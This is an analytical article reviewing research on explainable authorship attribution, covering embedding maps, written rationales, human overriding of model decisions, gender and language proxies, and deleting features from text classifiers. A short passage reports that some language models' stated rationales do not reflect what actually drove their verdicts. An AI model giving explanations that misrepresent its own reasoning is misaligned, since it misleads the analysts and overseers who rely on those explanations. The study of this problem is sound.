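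The tool first runs the four authors' texts through the model, together with a background corpus. For the user test, the researchers sampled 10,000 Reddit authors with three to ten texts each, then dropped those who didn't belong to a cluster. That left 2,252 authors, so the map omits more than three quarters of the sample and probably looks tidier than the model's actual space.

A method called t-SNE then reduces the embeddings to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. On the tool's web page, *Author Attribution (AA) Explainability Tool*, a star marks the mystery author, diamonds mark the candidates and grey dots mark the background authors. The map is only a rough guide because the model compares authors in the full embedding space, where points that touch on the screen may be some distance apart.

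Next, the user zooms into a region. The tool sends GPT-4o texts by up to ten of the region's authors and prompts it to list the features of writing style that the texts share. Gram2Vec adds a list of the most frequent grammatical features in the region. The user picks a feature from each list, and the tool highlights the matching passages in the four authors' texts, in yellow for GPT-4o's features and blue for Gram2Vec's. Gram2Vec finds its passages with counting rules that anyone can check, whereas GPT-4o both names a vague feature like "expressions of uncertainty" and selects the passages that match it.

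GPT-4o gets no information about the embedding model's computations. It is also prompted only for what the texts have in common, not for what sets them apart from the rest of Reddit. If nearly everyone on Reddit writes informally, "informal language" would be a correct answer but would not explain the embedding model's output.

### Shared style or shared Python?

The paper's example uses the Wegmann model, the fairest and least accurate of the five in the shortlist audit. It predicted candidate 3, who is in a tight cluster with the mystery author on the map, away from the other two candidates. Zooming in lists style features, including exclamations, expressions of uncertainty, direct address to the reader and many quotation marks. The highlights for these features are densest in the texts of the mystery author and candidate 3. Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues present this as concrete evidence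 of a common style, though they don't say whether candidate 3 was the true author.

The mystery author and candidate 3 write about similar topics, which the paper doesn't mention. The mystery author warns that ordinary dictionaries in Python (a way of storing data) are not guaranteed to keep their order, and candidate 3 tells someone to use an ordered dictionary anyway. Both also write about apps and Google, while candidate 1's subjects include pet food and a jacket, and candidate 2 writes about race. A system that used only topic would therefore have picked candidate 3 as well. The quotation marks may also partly reflect topic, because programmers often put them around the names of commands and programs.

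However, there are good reasons to doubt that this model relied on topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained it on sets of three Reddit comments. The first two were by the same author, and the third was by someone else in the same conversation as the first. The model had to place the first comment closer to the second than to the third. Every different-author pair came from a single conversation, compared with 27% of the same-author pairs, so a shared topic did not indicate that two comments had the same author.

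The tests used the same format, in which random guessing is right 50% of the time. Models trained this way scored 68% when the third comment came from the same conversation and 70% when it was chosen at random. Models trained with random third comments scored 77% when the third comment was random but only 59% when it came from the same conversation, so they had relied heavily on topic.

*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless says that content can confuse the Wegmann model. On texts from five websites, the Wegmann model ranked the true author in the top eight only 16% of the time, compared with 72% for the paper's own model. But a low score can also mean that a model learned style poorly, so Wegmann and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of whether content confuses their model.

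IXAM's highlights can't show whether the model used the exclamation marks or the Python, because they would look the same either way. A user could investigate by uploading one version of the case without the comments about Python, and another with candidate 2 replaced by a different Python programmer. If candidate 3 then stopped being the closest match, or the new programmer came just as close, topic would be the likely reason. The paper suggests such edits as future work and acknowledges that its explanations may be plausible without being faithful.

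### The fixed descriptions that came before

Zeng and colleagues had already questioned the faithfulness of an earlier method from the same group. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (Alshomary, Ri and colleagues, 2024) first groups the training authors into clusters. A language model describes the style of each training document, and the descriptions are shortened and merged into 1,470 features. The method then divides each feature's frequency in a cluster by its frequency in the whole training set, so that features everyone shares don't stand out, a safeguard that IXAM's prompt lacks. For a new text, the method takes the features of the closest clusters, and ChatGPT rewrites them as a paragraph.

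The clusters represent the model fairly well. Similarities computed only from texts' closeness to the clusters had a correlation of 0.79 with the model's own similarities. The evidence for the features used to describe each cluster is weaker. Three raters scored features for 40 texts, from 1 (doesn't apply) to 3 (applies often). Features from the closest cluster averaged 2.41. Features from the least similar cluster still averaged 2.10, so many of the features are apparently general enough to fit almost anyone.

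The best-known result is a gain of 20 percentage points in average human accuracy, from 57% without descriptions to 77% with them. Four hired annotators had to pick which of three candidate texts was by the same author as a given text. Two annotators did each of the 40 tasks, 20 of which included descriptions. Three annotators did better with descriptions, and the fourth scored 71% both with and without them.

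These figures cover only the tasks that the model got right. On the other fifth, the annotators failed to find the true author with or without descriptions. The study therefore provides no evidence that the explanations help people catch the model's mistakes, which is the help a wrongly named person needs. The gain is also small in absolute terms. The individual scores of 43%, 71% and 83% match 3/7, 5/7 and 5/6 after rounding, so the gain may be one or two more correct answers per person.

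Agreement between annotators rose from 0.03 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The descriptions may have improved people's judgement, or they may just have pushed everyone toward the same answers.

### Three people, thirty tasks

IXAM's user test asked a more useful question, namely whether the model's answer was right. Three graduate students who knew the field did ten tasks each, first five with fixed descriptions and then five with IXAM. In each set of five, the model was right three times and wrong twice. The participants also rated their confidence in their own judgement from 1 to 5:

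| Participant | Fixed: judged correctly | Fixed: confidence when model right / wrong | IXAM: judged correctly | IXAM: confidence when model right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.7 / 5.0 | 4 of 5 | 5.0 / 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 3.3 / 3.0 | 4 of 5 | 4.7 / 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 4.7 / 5.0 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 / 3.5 |

With each system, 13 of 15 answers were correct, so the test shows no difference in accuracy. Even if the 15 answers were independent, that score would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

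Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues put more weight on confidence, which with IXAM was clearly lower when the model was wrong. They take this as a sign that IXAM's explanations are easier to interpret, since an explanation of a wrong answer ought to make less sense. That's possible, but the ratings measure participants' confidence in their own verdicts, not their trust in the model. With the fixed descriptions, participant 1 recognised both wrong predictions and was fully confident each time. That is the ideal result, although hesitation is also useful if it makes an investigator look again.

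Participants also agreed more on which style features were relevant when they used IXAM, with an overlap of 38%, compared with 3% for the fixed descriptions. Part of this difference may come from the format, since IXAM offers short lists of named features, while the fixed descriptions are flowery paragraphs. In the Python example, those paragraphs describe all four authors as informal or conversational. Agreement on a feature also doesn't show that the model used it.

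All three participants rated IXAM's explanations as more helpful, at 4 or 5 out of 5 compared with 1 or 2. But they always used IXAM second, when they had more practice, and one of its developers had just demonstrated it to them. A test with three people can show that the tool is usable and worth a proper trial, but not that it improves decisions.

Neither the paper nor the tool's web page describes a way to correct the model, so a user who suspects that Python explains the match can only make corrections case by case. The researchers also did not measure fairness, for example by comparing errors or explanations between groups of authors.

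That matters because both systems describe a person using the other people in their cluster. In the Python example, candidate 1's fixed description quotes an obscene outburst by somebody else in the cluster. If most people in a cluster share a dialect, the description may present that dialect as one suspect's personal style. Colouring the background authors by group, where they have disclosed their group, would make such clusters easier to spot.

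### Written rationales for verification

Another approach is to have a language model write out its reasons. *CAVE* (Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to do this for authorship verification, using rationales written by GPT-4 Turbo. For each of eight aspects, such as punctuation, tone and sentence structure, the model writes a comment and a label of YES (same author), NO or MAYBE. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 and a final YES or NO.

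This format lets a program check whether the rationale fits the verdict. Let $n_Y$, $n_N$ and $n_M$ be the numbers of YES, NO and MAYBE labels. The output passes if

$$\text{verdict YES:}\quad \text{score} \ge 0.5 \;\text{ and }\; n_Y + n_M > n_N$$

$$\text{verdict NO:}\quad \text{score} \le 0.5 \;\text{ and }\; n_N + n_M > n_Y$$

In one example about two film reviews, CAVE produced four NOs, two YESes, two MAYBEs, a score of 0.375 and the verdict NO. This verdict passes the check because the NOs and MAYBEs together outnumber the YESes. But the check is lenient, since either verdict would pass with three YESes, three NOs, two MAYBEs and a score of 0.5.

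At least 99% of CAVE's outputs passed the check on each of the three test collections, compared with 67% to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo given the same instructions without examples. CAVE's accuracy was much lower, at 74% for film reviews, 63% for fan fiction and 61% for blogs, compared with 50% for guessing. About four in ten blog verdicts were therefore wrong, and nearly all of those wrong verdicts came with a rationale that passed the check.

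The check also doesn't test whether the comments are true. Three annotators reviewed the rationales for 150 pairs of texts. In 78% of cases overall, all three agreed that the details in a comment matched the texts, but for comments on punctuation the figure was only 42% (63 of 150). CAVE sometimes mentioned brackets or ellipses that weren't in the texts.

Still, reading many rationales uncovered spurious signals. The fan fiction collection had double quotation marks in place of apostrophes throughout, and CAVE's rationales listed this as evidence that two texts shared an author. They also listed "urlLink", apparently a formatting leftover from the blog platform, as evidence of shared authorship, and differences in topic as evidence of different authors. The annotators recognised the formatting quirks because they had seen them in many pairs. An investigator with a single case could easily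 take "urlLink" for a personal habit.

Even a consistent and accurate rationale may not describe how the model decided. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models to make claims that a program could verify. In a test with computer code, the claims reached a 98.6% match with the program's results, but the surrounding prose described unrelated algorithms. Man and colleagues found that training their authorship model to write explanations made it more accurate, but they say the fidelity of the results needs more research. Another language model had written the training explanations to fit answers it had been given.

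Editing the text is a more direct test of whether a stated reason affects the verdict. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to judge whether texts were written by humans or machines, and to list their observations, with quotations, before giving a verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in the text showed that the text predated language models. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that contained dates. For Opus 5.5 and two other leading models, this changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who had the ideas, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it changed 30 verdicts on the ideas. Reading the rationales alone would not have revealed that dates influenced DeepSeek but made almost no difference to the other three models.

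## Overruling single decisions with the help of highlighted words

An investigator working on a single case sees the name the model suggests, perhaps with a few highlighted words, and either accepts or overrules it. Whether these corrections make the system fairer depends on which decisions people overrule. Several experiments have measured this, but only one of those described here involved authorship.

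### When overruling helps

Take a system that answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether two texts have the same author. It gets $R$ answers right and $W$ wrong. A person then overrules a share $c$ of the wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share $d$ of the right ones, which spoils them. The number of errors changes by

$$dR - cW$$

so errors fall only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{R}{W}$$

If the system is right nine times out of ten, a person improves on it only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the system is right only half the time, being slightly more likely to overrule wrong answers is enough, so a better system is harder to improve on. Having many candidates adds to the difficulty because rejecting a wrong name doesn't supply the right one, though it does spare the person named.

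For fairness, the overrides must also narrow the gap between groups, and they can do that while making the decisions worse. Suppose a verification system checks 100 native and 100 non-native speakers against anonymous texts. In each group, 50 people wrote the text in question and 50 did not. The system wrongly matches 5 of the innocent native speakers and 10 of the innocent non-native speakers, and it misses 10 true authors in each group. An analyst notices that the highlighted features for non-native speakers are mostly typical learner habits, such as missing articles. She distrusts these matches and overturns half of them, but she can't tell the true ones from the false ones:

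| | False matches (50 innocent people) | Missed matches (50 true authors) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Non-native speakers, system alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Non-native speakers, half of the matches overturned at random | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Non-native speakers, 5 false and 2 true matches overturned | 5 | 12 | 17 |

The analyst has closed the gap in false matches, but errors across both groups have risen from 35 to 50. She could have done the same by tossing a coin for each match, without looking at any explanation. A good explanation should let her reach the same equality with fewer errors than before, as in the last row.

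The coin toss might still be defensible, because 50 missed matches might be better than 35 false ones. An innocent person may lose a job over a false match, while a missed match may only let a troll keep an extra account. But in that case, openly setting a stricter threshold would be more honest than relying on an analyst's suspicion.

### Choosing between two authors

Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Author?*, tested this on authorship. They gave 95 online participants ten puzzles each. Each puzzle had a mystery post and two writing samples, one by the post's author. Participants first chose a sample on their own, then saw the system's answer, in most cases with an explanation, and could change their choice. The system was right on five puzzles and wrong on the other five, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%.

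All three passages in a puzzle came from the same document and shared a topic, so people had to rely on style. This also excluded errors of the "visa" kind, which people are probably best at spotting. The experiment therefore tests whether people can judge arguments about style, which is harder.

The study used two kinds of explanation. A feature-based rationale was a short text in which a language model compared the mystery post with each candidate's punctuation, tone, sentence structure and other features. It named features in prose and did not highlight or score individual words. A style rewrite was a version of the mystery post in a candidate's style. Participants who saw rewrites got one for each candidate, because the real author's version should need fewer changes. One group saw only the system's answer, a second also saw rationales, a third also saw rewrites, and a fourth also saw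 both.

These explanations had some connection to the answers, because one copy of the model chose an author after reading the rationales, another chose after reading the rewrites, and the researchers kept only the puzzles where the two agreed. But in a preliminary test, the same model named the right author 92% of the time when asked directly, compared with 57% when it worked from rationales and 67% when it worked from rewrites. An investigator who only wanted the right name would therefore have been much better off with the unexplained answer.

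No type of explanation improved participants' overall accuracy. In all four groups, accuracy rose modestly when the system was right and fell when it was wrong. This fits the earlier result of Alshomary and colleagues, whose gain of 20 percentage points came only from tasks that the model got right.

Bao and colleagues also counted how often people made good use of the system. With two candidates, a person who was right at first while the system was wrong overrules it simply by sticking to the original answer. The counts in the table are worked out from the published shares, which fit groups of 24 people, or 23 for the group that saw both explanations:

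| What people saw | System right: person switched from wrong to right | System wrong: person was right and stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13 of 120 (10.8%) | 56 of 120 (46.7%) |
| Rationales | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 59 of 120 (49.2%) |
| Rewrites | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 65 of 120 (54.2%) |
| Both | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 37 of 115 (32.2%) |

In the middle column, the groups differ by at most five trials, which is too few to mean much. In the last column, people with rewrites resisted the system's errors nine more times than people who saw only its answer. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that rewrites support appropriate reliance. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the totals include puzzles that people got wrong from the start. A group that happened to be better at the task would score higher here whatever explanations it saw.

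There is better evidence that showing both explanations does harm. When the system was wrong, people who saw both were significantly less accurate than they had been in their own first answers (p = 0.0003). They also reported the largest drop in mental effort and time pressure. Because the display that misled people most also felt the easiest to use, asking users which display they like would be a poor way to choose one.

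Confidence rose in every group, whether the system was right or wrong, and rose most when people saw rationales. Confident analysts are less likely to ask for a second opinion, so this increase could matter as much as accuracy.

Bao and colleagues did not test highlighted words, but they asked participants which other kinds of help they would have liked. People who mostly followed the system when it was right ranked highlighted keywords last, while those who mostly followed it when it was wrong were fairly keen on them. These answers reflect preferences, not effects, so the highlights might still have turned out to be useful.

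Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results on whether explanations help people resist errors. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment on incomes and biographies in which examples helped people override wrong advice, while feature-based explanations made them rely too much on the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that features, examples or both together improved any form of reliance, compared with advice without an explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at accepting correct advice, so the explanations seem to have made them more sceptical in general.

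Cau and Spano (2025) found that the effect of explanations can depend on the person using them. Explanations of single decisions raised accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. If the same holds for authorship models, an agency couldn't assume that explanations are safest with analysts who enjoy effortful thinking.

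### "She" in a biography

Bao and colleagues did not compare groups of authors, so the evidence on gaps between groups comes from other work. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had 600 people decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. The classifier had only these two labels, and highlighted words served the same purpose as in an authorship tool.

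The researchers trained two logistic regressions. One could use only 543 words typical of the two jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only 214 words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". LIME then highlighted the words that mattered most to each model. Both models made the same recommendations for the 14 biographies in the experiment, so what the two groups of participants saw differed only in the highlighting. A third group saw the recommendations without highlighting.

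Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed the stereotype. Three women professors came out as teachers, and three men who were teachers came out as professors. Schoeffer and colleagues call it a demotion when a professor ends up labelled as a teacher, and a promotion when the reverse happens:

| | No highlighting | Task words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
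| Gap between women and men in wrongful demotions | 19.3 points | larger | 9.7 points |
| Gap between women and men in wrongful promotions | 19.0 points | larger | smaller |
| Perceived fairness of the model (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 57.1% of the time.

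Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when gendered words were highlighted than when task words were. People who saw gendered words highlighted overruled correct recommendations significantly more often than people who saw no highlighting (p = 0.012). They also overruled more of the wrong recommendations, but the ratio of wrong to correct recommendations they overruled did not improve.

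Without highlighting, participants demoted 41.3% of the female professors and 21.9% of the male professors. They promoted 58.9% of the male teachers and 39.9% of the female teachers. Gendered highlights halved the gap in demotions, partly by reducing demotions of women and partly by increasing demotions of men. Each of these changes was only marginally significant on its own. This is a milder form of the third row of the invented example, with a smaller gap and no gain in accuracy.

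Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying that the explanations don't lead people to "better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The claim about quality matches the results. The claim about fairness is too strong for the gendered highlights if fairness means similar error rates, because the gap in error rates did shrink. It is fair to say, though, that the highlights didn't help people find the individuals who were wrongly treated.

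Highlighting task words made both gaps worse. People corrected fewer of the wrong recommendations for men and overturned more of the right ones for women. They also rated the model as much fairer, even though its recommendations were the same. A vendor could exploit this by displaying only features that look respectable, a practice researchers call "fairwashing". In an authorship tool, a list of function words and punctuation marks might reassure users in the same way, even if those features are proxies for the writer's native language.

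People who thought the model was less fair overruled it more often. Those who gave it the lowest fairness rating overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overruled 31%. But the mix of good and bad overrides was about the same at every rating, so suspicion did not help people choose which recommendations to overrule.

### Why a bad reason doesn't reveal a wrong answer

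The gendered model counts "she" as evidence for "teacher" in every woman's biography, whether she works at a school or a university. Highlighting "she" shows that the model is using gender, but not whether a particular woman is a teacher, because the word appears either way.

In terms of probability, let $h$ be the event that a suspicious word is highlighted. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid h)}{P(\text{right}\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid \text{wrong})}{P(h\mid \text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

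In the experiment, gendered words appeared about as often in correct recommendations as in wrong ones, so the first fraction on the right-hand side was about 1. Seeing a gendered word therefore left the odds of an error roughly unchanged.

A highlight can do better than that in a model that mixes good and bad features. Suppose an authorship verification model is right 90% of the time, and "visa" is the top word in 40% of its wrong decisions but only 10% of its right ones. When "visa" comes top, the odds of an error are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, or a probability of 31%. This is about three times the usual risk, which is a good reason to look again, but an analyst who overrules every such decision will be wrong 69% of the time. Overruling them all would reduce errors only if "visa" were more than nine times as common a top word in wrong decisions as in right ones, and here it is four times as common.

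The experiment may slightly understate how much explanations help here, because each participant saw only one kind of highlighting. Participants couldn't compare a decision that rested on "she" with one that rested on "faculty", as users of a real tool often could. Schoeffer and colleagues also chose biographies that were hard to classify and left out errors that go against the stereotype. With easier texts, a person who distrusts the highlighted words could find the answer by reading the rest. This is less likely to work for authorship, since most people can't tell who wrote a text by reading it more carefully.

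### When the feature is only a proxy

Many proxies are harder to recognise than an openly gendered word like "she". Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with 350 people who predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. Participants saw a short table rather than a text. It listed the size and purpose of the loan and the applicant's job, employment status and state. It also showed some participants the applicant's gender and others the applicant's university, which could be a women's college and so a proxy for gender.

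The loans were real, but Goyal and colleagues invented the genders and universities so that they could control the bias. In the applications on display, the model approved 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The study measures fairness by demographic parity, the women's approval rate divided by the men's:

$$\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 0.67$$

A value of 1 means equal rates, and American anti-discrimination guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

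Each person judged ten applicants, received a disclosure and judged ten more. The bias disclosure told people that the model had failed the 80% rule. Some of those who saw universities also got a proxy disclosure, a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. About three in five participants saw explanations throughout, in the form of bars showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. The table shows the statistically significant changes:

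| What changed | Gender shown: rating of model's fairness | Gender shown: parity | University shown: rating of model's fairness | University shown: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | −0.89 | −0.13 | none | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | none | none | none | none |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, no explanations | not tested | not tested | −0.42 | none |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | none | none | −0.43 | +0.10 |
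| Bias and proxy disclosed, with explanations | not tested | not tested | −0.66 | +0.16 |

Explanations alone made decisions less equal. People who saw them approved fewer women than people who didn't, whether the explanations showed gender or the proxy. They noticed that the model was unfair only when gender was shown. Participants' written comments suggest one reason. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had deliberately picked colleges with similar rankings. The participant had probably taken the model's negative weight as a sign of the college's quality.

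Telling people about the bias and the proxy without showing them explanations changed their opinion of the model but had no detectable effect on their decisions. They knew the model was biased but perhaps couldn't tell which decisions the bias had affected. When they also saw explanations, they approved more women and parity improved.

This is only weak support for providing explanations and full disclosure together, because the improvement is measured from a low starting point. People who had both did not reach significantly better parity than people who had neither. The disclosures mostly repaired the damage that the explanations had done. Also, no group went through both rounds without any disclosure, so some of the change may come from practice or from the survey between the rounds, which asked whether the model was fair to different genders.

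The accuracy figures are even harder to interpret. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points when gender was shown and 2 when university was, and disclosures with explanations lowered it by about 2 in the university case. But Goyal and colleagues had assigned the genders so that women in the data repaid less often, and their accuracy measure takes this into account, so approving fewer women tends to count as more accurate. The fall in accuracy after disclosure and the rise in parity therefore don't show how well people judged individual applicants.

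Goyal and colleagues cite another experiment, on rental housing, in which explanations also led people to make less fair decisions. The effect persisted after the model and its explanations were removed. If this happens to forensic analysts, a biased tool could affect their decisions even in cases where they don't use it.

A more recent study of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), had more encouraging results. It tested explanations of fairness itself instead of word or feature scores. With these explanations, participants' decisions to deny parole were significantly more often correct, meaning that the person did go on to reoffend. Overall accuracy barely changed. The improvement is on only one measure, but it supports a suggestion by Schoeffer and colleagues that tools should show people directly how a system treats different groups.

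For an authorship tool, a bias disclosure might state that the system wrongly matches non-native speakers twice as often as native speakers. A proxy disclosure might add that dropping "the" is common among speakers of certain languages, ideally with the rate for people of a similar background. Even though the loan study had only one strong proxy, some participants couldn't remember which colleges were for women. An authorship model may use hundreds of features, each weakly related to a writer's background, so an analyst would need the relevant figures next to each highlighted feature.

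## Deleting words from a classifier: two user experiments

Deleting a word like "visa" from a model would, if it works as intended, spare an analyst from repeatedly overruling the same kind of match. Two user experiments tested deleting words from models that classify texts by subject or sentiment rather than author, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The idea of correcting a model through its explanations is older than either experiment. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which a system shows the reasons for its predictions and the user corrects those reasons. The paper's program, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. It listed every word the classifier used, with bars showing how strongly the word pointed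 to each sport. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Dragging a bar up had the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to that sport's training messages.

The classifier started with ten labelled messages and ten words. For half an hour, 40 people could edit words and label messages, while 37 others could only label. The editors removed most of the original ten words and added about 35 new ones, and their classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the label-only group. But the label-only group labelled an average of 182 messages each, while the editors labelled 47. When the researchers recalculated the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. Editing words was therefore a good substitute for labels that people had no time to collect, but not for a larger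 training set. *LIMEADE*, a later system that uses people's advice to update opaque models, had mixed results on whether giving advice is easier than labelling more examples.

Kulesza and colleagues also warned that users can make a model's predictions worse, and gave EluciDebug an undo button.

### Posters' names in a topic classifier

The classifier that separated Christianity from atheism by words like "Posting" has the reverse of the usual problem with authorship models, in which topic influences what should be a judgement of style. It judged topic partly by the names of prolific posters, which are traces of who wrote a message.

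To find out how much damage this did, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. These pages came from a different source, so newsgroup headers and posters' names were no help with them. The researchers also made a cleaner version of the classifier by removing many of the bad features from the training messages by hand:

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
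|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

On the web pages, the original classifier's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet a developer who had only the newsgroup test messages would have concluded that cleaning made the classifier worse.

The user experiment asked whether people with no training in machine learning could do the cleaning. Nobody can read the explanations of a thousand messages, so somebody has to choose a few. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a procedure called SP-LIME, which looks for a small set of messages whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. It first runs LIME on every message and gives each word $j$ an overall importance

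$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's LIME score in message $i$. A set of messages $V$ then has the coverage

$$c(V) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{words}(V)} I_j$$

where $\text{words}(V)$ are the words that appear in the explanation of at least one message in the set. The procedure picks the message with the highest coverage, then whichever message adds the most *new* coverage, and so on until it reaches the number that the user is willing to read. This shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

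In the earlier collection of 100 texts, a plain average made "however" look five times as important as "visa". The square roots of their total scores are 4.2 and 1.9, a smaller gap. More importantly, once the set includes a text with "however", another one adds nothing for that word, while the first text with "visa" still adds 1.9. Like a random selection, SP-LIME can still miss both "visa" texts, because texts with other unseen words may be chosen first, but it at least looks for words not on the list.

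### Three rounds of deletion

In each round, a crowd worker saw ten messages with up to ten highlighted words each and marked the words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people did the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people worked on each of these in the second round, and five more on each of the resulting 50 in the third, which left 250 final classifiers. The workers knew the basics about religion and were not told that the web pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier.

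Accuracy on the web pages improved on average, and it improved more when SP-LIME chose the messages than when they were chosen at random. Ribeiro and colleagues plot the accuracy after each round but don't give the values in the text, so the only exact figures are 57.3% for the original classifier and 69.0% for the hand-cleaned version. The classifiers also became more alike from round to round. When the first person chose words badly, later people tended to correct the mistakes.

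The workers were not very selective. Three rounds of ten messages with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, and workers who saw messages picked by SP-LIME deleted 200 on average, at least two thirds of what they saw. Workers who saw random messages deleted 157 on average, so part of SP-LIME's advantage may come from the larger number of deletions. The experiment also had no group that deleted words without explanations, for instance from a list of the most frequent words. However, the paper cites an earlier study in which people looked at many classification mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong, which suggests that the highlighting mattered.

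*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) later used the same newsgroup messages and web pages to test switching off features inside a neural network instead of deleting words.

### Fifty-six words from film reviews

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, suspected that tools of this kind lead people to make local decisions, meaning edits made in response to one word or one error without considering the whole model. They recruited 25 people who had taken machine learning courses or built models themselves. Each participant got a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive from negative. Its roughly 6,460 features were single words and sequences of two or three words.

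The participants judged the 56 most informative words one at a time. For each word, they saw ten review snippets containing it and the model's F1 scores with and without it. The scores came from a development set, 100 separate reviews used to check changes during the editing. If a participant called a word irrelevant, the program deleted it and retrained the model before showing the next word. Afterwards, the researchers tested the original and final models on 2,500 reviews that had not been used during the editing.

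Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). This is slightly odd, because they also give a standard deviation of 0.019 for the change, which with 25 people would put the average change almost three standard errors below zero. Whichever figure is right, up to half an hour of expert attention did not improve the average model. Some individual models did improve, but the researchers found nothing that distinguished them, and even those models alternated between improving and worsening along the way.

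### How careful editing overfits

Overfitting means learning chance patterns in a particular sample. With 100 reviews in the development set, each review changes accuracy by about one percentage point. The two scores on the screen differed by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, which is a lot for one feature out of 6,460, so much of the difference was probably chance. A person who always keeps the version with the higher score will gradually fit the model to those 100 reviews. The development score then rises even if the model gets no better at judging new reviews.

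This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the participants paid little attention to the scores. On average, they deleted 28.3 of the 56 words, and 25.8 words had scores that favoured deletion. The two lists shared 14.2 words; they would have shared about 13 if participants had ignored the scores entirely. Participants later rated the importance of the scores at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own sense of whether a word was positive or negative.

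Wu and colleagues call this second danger over-confidence. In a preliminary experiment, 100 crowd workers had shown the same tendency, and their decisions depended about three times as much on how emotional a word was as on the invented scores next to it. This is a problem because a word's ordinary meaning is a rough guide to its use in film reviews. "Oscar" is neutral in the sentiment dictionary the researchers used, but in a film review it can be high praise.

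Most deletions were also incomplete. The number of features never fell below 6,404, which is 6,460 minus 56, so each deletion removed exactly one feature. Someone who deleted "worst" would have left "the worst" in the model if that phrase appeared in at least two of the 400 training reviews. The same could easily happen in an authorship model like the one in the Reddit audit, which used word and character sequences. Deleting "visa" might leave "a visa", "my visa" and "vis".

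### When simulated edits helped

Twenty-five people and one dataset are a small basis for generalizing, so Wu and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the users and ran them 97,200 times. A program accepted or rejected each edit according to the word's sentiment, the development score, or a mixture of the two based on the 25 participants' decisions. It made one of three kinds of edit: deleting features, replacing a word with longer phrases that contain it, or starting from the worst-misclassified text and changing features until the model classified it correctly. Each run continued until the program had rejected 1,000 edits in a row, so the simulation did not account for fatigue.

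| What varied | F1 rose on average | No significant effect | F1 fell on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Film reviews | | Tweets, emails (spam or not) |
| Labelled texts available | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Algorithm | | Random forest, support vector machine | Logistic regression |
| Reason for accepting an edit | | Sentiment, score, mixture | |
| Kind of edit | | Delete, replace, fix the worst error | |

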